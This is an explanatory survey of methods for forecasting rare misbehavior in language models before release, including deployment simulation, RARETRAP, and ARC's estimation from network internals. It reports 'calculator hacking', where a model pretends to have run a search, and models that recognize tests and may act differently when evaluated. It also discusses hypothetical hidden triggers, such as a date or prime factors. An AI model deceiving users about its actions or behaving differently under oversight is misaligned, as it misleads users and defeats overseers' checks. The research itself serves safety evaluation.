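OpenAI has tried to avoid the mismatch between test queries and real ones by testing models on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A language model then checks each reply for specified kinds of misbehavior, and the frequency of each kind is the forecast.

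The main test covered 20 categories of misbehavior by GPT-5.4, such as hateful content and deceiving users about tool use. The researchers registered forecasts before the model's release. They revised the forecasts after the release, having made the simulation more realistic, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real outcomes. They also analyzed earlier GPT-5 releases retrospectively.

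The simulation predicted the direction of changes in misbehavior more accurately than OpenAI's existing safety tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which both methods covered a category of misbehavior and its real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the misbehavior would become more or less common in 12 of them (92%), and the existing tests did so in 7 (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing tests in 16.

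A much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model, was about as accurate as the simulation overall, mainly because many frequencies hardly changed. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so it is most useful for detecting substantial changes, which are what developers most need to know about before a release.

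The simulation's largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The rates of failure in the replays should have matched those in real use but often did not, so the simulated environment must have differed from the real one. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

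The environment matters even more for agents, which may use tools hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another model imitate the tools for about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using a coding agent. That model had access to the original code and to records of earlier tool use. A language model then did no better than chance at telling the real continuations from the simulated ones.

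Outsiders do not have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still good enough for a rough independent check.

### The rarest misbehavior an audit could detect

Researchers can forecast how often a kind of misbehavior will occur only if they know to look for it, so Williams and colleagues also had an automated system search conversations for new kinds. They predicted that an audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies would find no new kind with a frequency of 0.00286% (about 1 in 35,000) or higher, and it found none.

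The threshold comes from a calculation like the one behind the rule of three. A misbehavior at exactly that frequency would appear about 20 times on average in 700,000 replies, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers assumed that the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. With ten new kinds of misbehavior at that frequency, the chance of missing at least one would therefore be at most 5%.

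In a service that writes a billion replies a day, a misbehavior just below the threshold could still occur more than 28,000 times daily. Little evidence supports the assumption that the audit detects anything that appears ten times. The only significant new misbehavior in the period was calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The audit detected it in a retrospective test, but subtle deception might be harder to recognize.

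Williams and colleagues add that a catastrophic failure with a rate of one in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. They suggest using importance sampling to replay more of the risky conversations. That wouldn't help with failures that arise from a new capability, because people will not yet have asked the old model to use it.

### Models that recognize a test

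A model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In the extreme case, a model misbehaves only when it believes a request is real, so passing an obviously artificial test gives no upper bound on how often it fails in real use.

To measure how recognizable tests are, Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of the model's work as tests or real use. The copies classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real conversations. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". The rate for simulated deployments was much closer to the rate for real conversations.

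Recognizing a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In tests of whether GPT-5.2 would misbehave, its reasoning explicitly mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of responses, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. The model reasoned about the oversight process more often, in about 62% to 76% of responses in the same tests and 0.12% in real conversations. These percentages don't measure how much this reasoning changed the model's behavior. But the more often a model recognizes tests, the weaker its good behavior in them is as evidence of how it behaves in real use.

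### Moving toward extreme responses in stages

The RARETRAP method estimates how often a model gives extreme responses, using only the model's prompts and responses. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied it to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They looked for excessively long responses and endless repetition, both of which waste computing power.

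The method begins with random prompts and scores how extreme each response is. It keeps the prompts with the most extreme responses, makes small random changes to them, and repeats with a stricter cutoff each time. Suppose each of three rounds keeps the top tenth, and 20% of the final responses pass the threshold of interest. The estimated probability is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. Some estimates took as few as 200 responses, while random testing would need thousands to produce one case that rare.

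These probabilities apply to artificial prompts, which the method assembles from random numbers and another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often a behavior occurs in real use. The estimates also varied considerably with the choice of vocabulary.

### Estimating a failure rate without finding a failure

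All of these methods need to find some failures or near-failures. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) are trying to forecast failures without such examples by working from the network's internal structure, as in the earlier example of 20 features that must all be active at once.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could trigger the bad behavior only by making the model infer that date, and a capable model might detect inconsistencies in their fake news articles. Someone who could trace the model's computation might instead find the step that checks the year.

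The testers would still have to describe a range of inputs, but they wouldn't have to find the right one. If they don't know who will be president in 2032, they can fill in the name and other details at random. Nearly all of the resulting articles would be unconvincing. But the bad behavior might require three components of the network to be active at once, each of which detects one detail. An algorithm that identified this structure could estimate the chance that all three are active together, even if no article in a sample had activated more than one. Developers could then train the model to lower that estimate.

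Even a rough estimate of a model's probability of causing a catastrophe might distinguish a harmless model from one that would deliberately cause a catastrophe under some conditions. The Alignment Research Center argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a model to carry out by accident, so the dangerous model should have a much higher probability of carrying them out.

This kind of explanation, unlike a saliency map or a written chain of thought, would describe how the network behaves over a whole distribution of inputs, including inputs that nobody has run. Researchers could check it on events common enough to count, by comparing the predicted frequency with the real one.

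### Results on small networks

ARC's first experiments used language models with one to four layers and roughly a million weights. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, ARC used the event that a model rated an arbitrary word, such as "tree", as the most likely next word. ARC ran the models a huge number of times to measure the event's true probability, which was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It limited each estimation method to about as much computing power as 100,000 runs.

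The best method based on the network's internals split the final activations from each run into two parts, then combined every first part with every second part. This turns 100,000 runs into 10 billion artificial ones, but it assumes the two parts are independent. Hilton reports that the method performed clearly better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling.

Later work makes that ranking less certain. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that the comparison adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. They also report that for the rarest words, importance sampling often found no input that triggered the event and so estimated its probability as zero.

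Parulekar and Liu propose a method that moves toward the rare event in stages, as RARETRAP does, but changes the network's activations instead of its prompts. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, it was more accurate than ARC's method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equal on the two-layer model. If underestimates count much more, as they might for a catastrophe, ARC's method can score better because it tends to overestimate.

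In May 2026, ARC published a method that doesn't run the network. The simplest case is a component that multiplies each of 100 independent inputs by a known weight and adds the results. If every input follows a bell curve, the output does too, and its spread can be calculated from the weights. The chance that the output is more than five standard deviations above average is about 1 in 3.5 million. Anyone can look up this probability, whereas a tester would have to run the component about 3.5 million times, on average, to see one such output.

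Real networks are harder because each layer also applies a step that distorts the bell curve, for example by replacing every negative number with zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting distribution with quantities called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the values depart from a bell curve. The method approximates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer until it reaches the output.

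The tests used networks with 256 units in each layer. With as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, sampling can't measure probabilities much below 1 in 5,695. For probabilities 100 times lower, about 1 in 570,000, the new method's typical error was under 30%. It outperformed the other methods tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than sampling could measure.

This method clearly succeeds at estimating rare events from a network's weights, but only for random, untrained networks whose inputs follow a known bell curve. In tests of estimating average output, its most elaborate version did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step, extending it to trained networks, to be much harder. Training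 creates specific dependencies between units that the current method would ignore.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* outlines a plan to estimate a model's probability of catastrophe and train the model to lower it. Researchers would detect structure as training adds it to the network and use that structure to improve the estimate. In principle, a model trained this way could learn to avoid an event that never occurred during its training.

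### The objection that the problem is intractable

David Matolcsi, who used to work on ARC's program, argues in *Low Probability Estimation* that the problem is extremely hard and perhaps impossible. In one of Matolcsi's examples, the prompt is ten random English words, and the task is to estimate the chance that ChatGPT writes at least 100 words in reply and ends with a particular threat. So many stories could lead to that ending that Matolcsi sees no way to add up their probabilities. If the model can search the web, the chance also depends on what it finds there.

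Another objection is that the failure rate depends on how people write prompts, so analyzing the network alone cannot determine it. Suppose a model fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. All three coincide in 8 prompts in a trillion if the properties are independent, but in 2 prompts in 10,000, or 25 million times as often, if they always appear together.

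ARC answers that an estimate needs to reflect only the correlations the model has learned. Matolcsi finds this reasonable for a model deliberately waiting for an opportunity to misbehave, since such a model must have some estimate of how likely that opportunity is. But the approach wouldn't help predict accidental misbehavior, because a model usually has no information about how often people will trigger it.

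A deliberate trigger might also lie outside any distribution that testers could write down. For example, a model could start misbehaving only once it receives the prime factors of a particular number that is too large for anyone to factor yet. Even if the testers guessed the scheme, random numbers would almost never be the right factors, so the estimated probability would be too small to notice.

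Matolcsi wrote before the May 2026 results, which show that analyzing a network's weights can outperform sampling for at least one class of networks. Those results don't address the arguments about real inputs or long text. A reply on behalf of ARC under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* reports that the plan has become much more concrete and now avoids one of the obstacles critics had raised. *ARC's research agenda*, an outside critique, lists other parts the plan still needs, including a mathematically precise rule for scoring an output as good or bad. Matolcsi is more optimistic about a more modest version of the plan, in which developers use simpler tools and treat the estimate only as a number to reduce in training.

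### What each method requires in advance

| Method | Behavior to look for | Input distribution | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Specified in advance | Test queries from the same source as real ones | Word probabilities or many repeated responses |
| Repeated sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Specified, with a judge to recognize it | None for one query, a sample of queries for a forecast | Weights |
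| Deployment simulation (Williams and colleagues) | Specified for forecasts, but an audit can find new kinds | Recent real conversations | Responses, and reasoning text for some categories |
| RARETRAP (Eshra and colleagues) | Specified, with a score for severity | Artificial prompts | Responses only |
| Estimation from internals (ARC) | Defined precisely enough to calculate | Described mathematically | Weights, and probably a record of training |

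Only the deployment simulation's forecasts have been checked against a released model's behavior in real use. Evaluations of the other methods compared their estimates with larger samples from the same source, which checks the statistics but not the assumption that real inputs resemble the test inputs. The deployment simulation is also the only method that could plausibly discover a kind of misbehavior nobody had specified, although that misbehavior must be common enough to appear in the sample.

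Several of these methods would fail on the faulty dam controller, which opens the gates fully when a gale blows during a drought. The controller always gives the same output for the same reading, so every elicitation probability is either 0 or 1, and there are no near misses to extrapolate from. It also jumps from closed gates to fully open ones, so a method that moves toward extreme outputs in stages would have no intermediate outputs to follow. Replaying 700,000 past readings would have about an even chance of including a gale during a drought, which occurs in one reading in a million.

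If ARC's approach worked on trained networks, an engineer could define the failure as "gates fully open when the water is low" and calculate its probability from the controller's weights, without having thought of gales. The engineer would still need weather records to know how often gales and droughts coincide.
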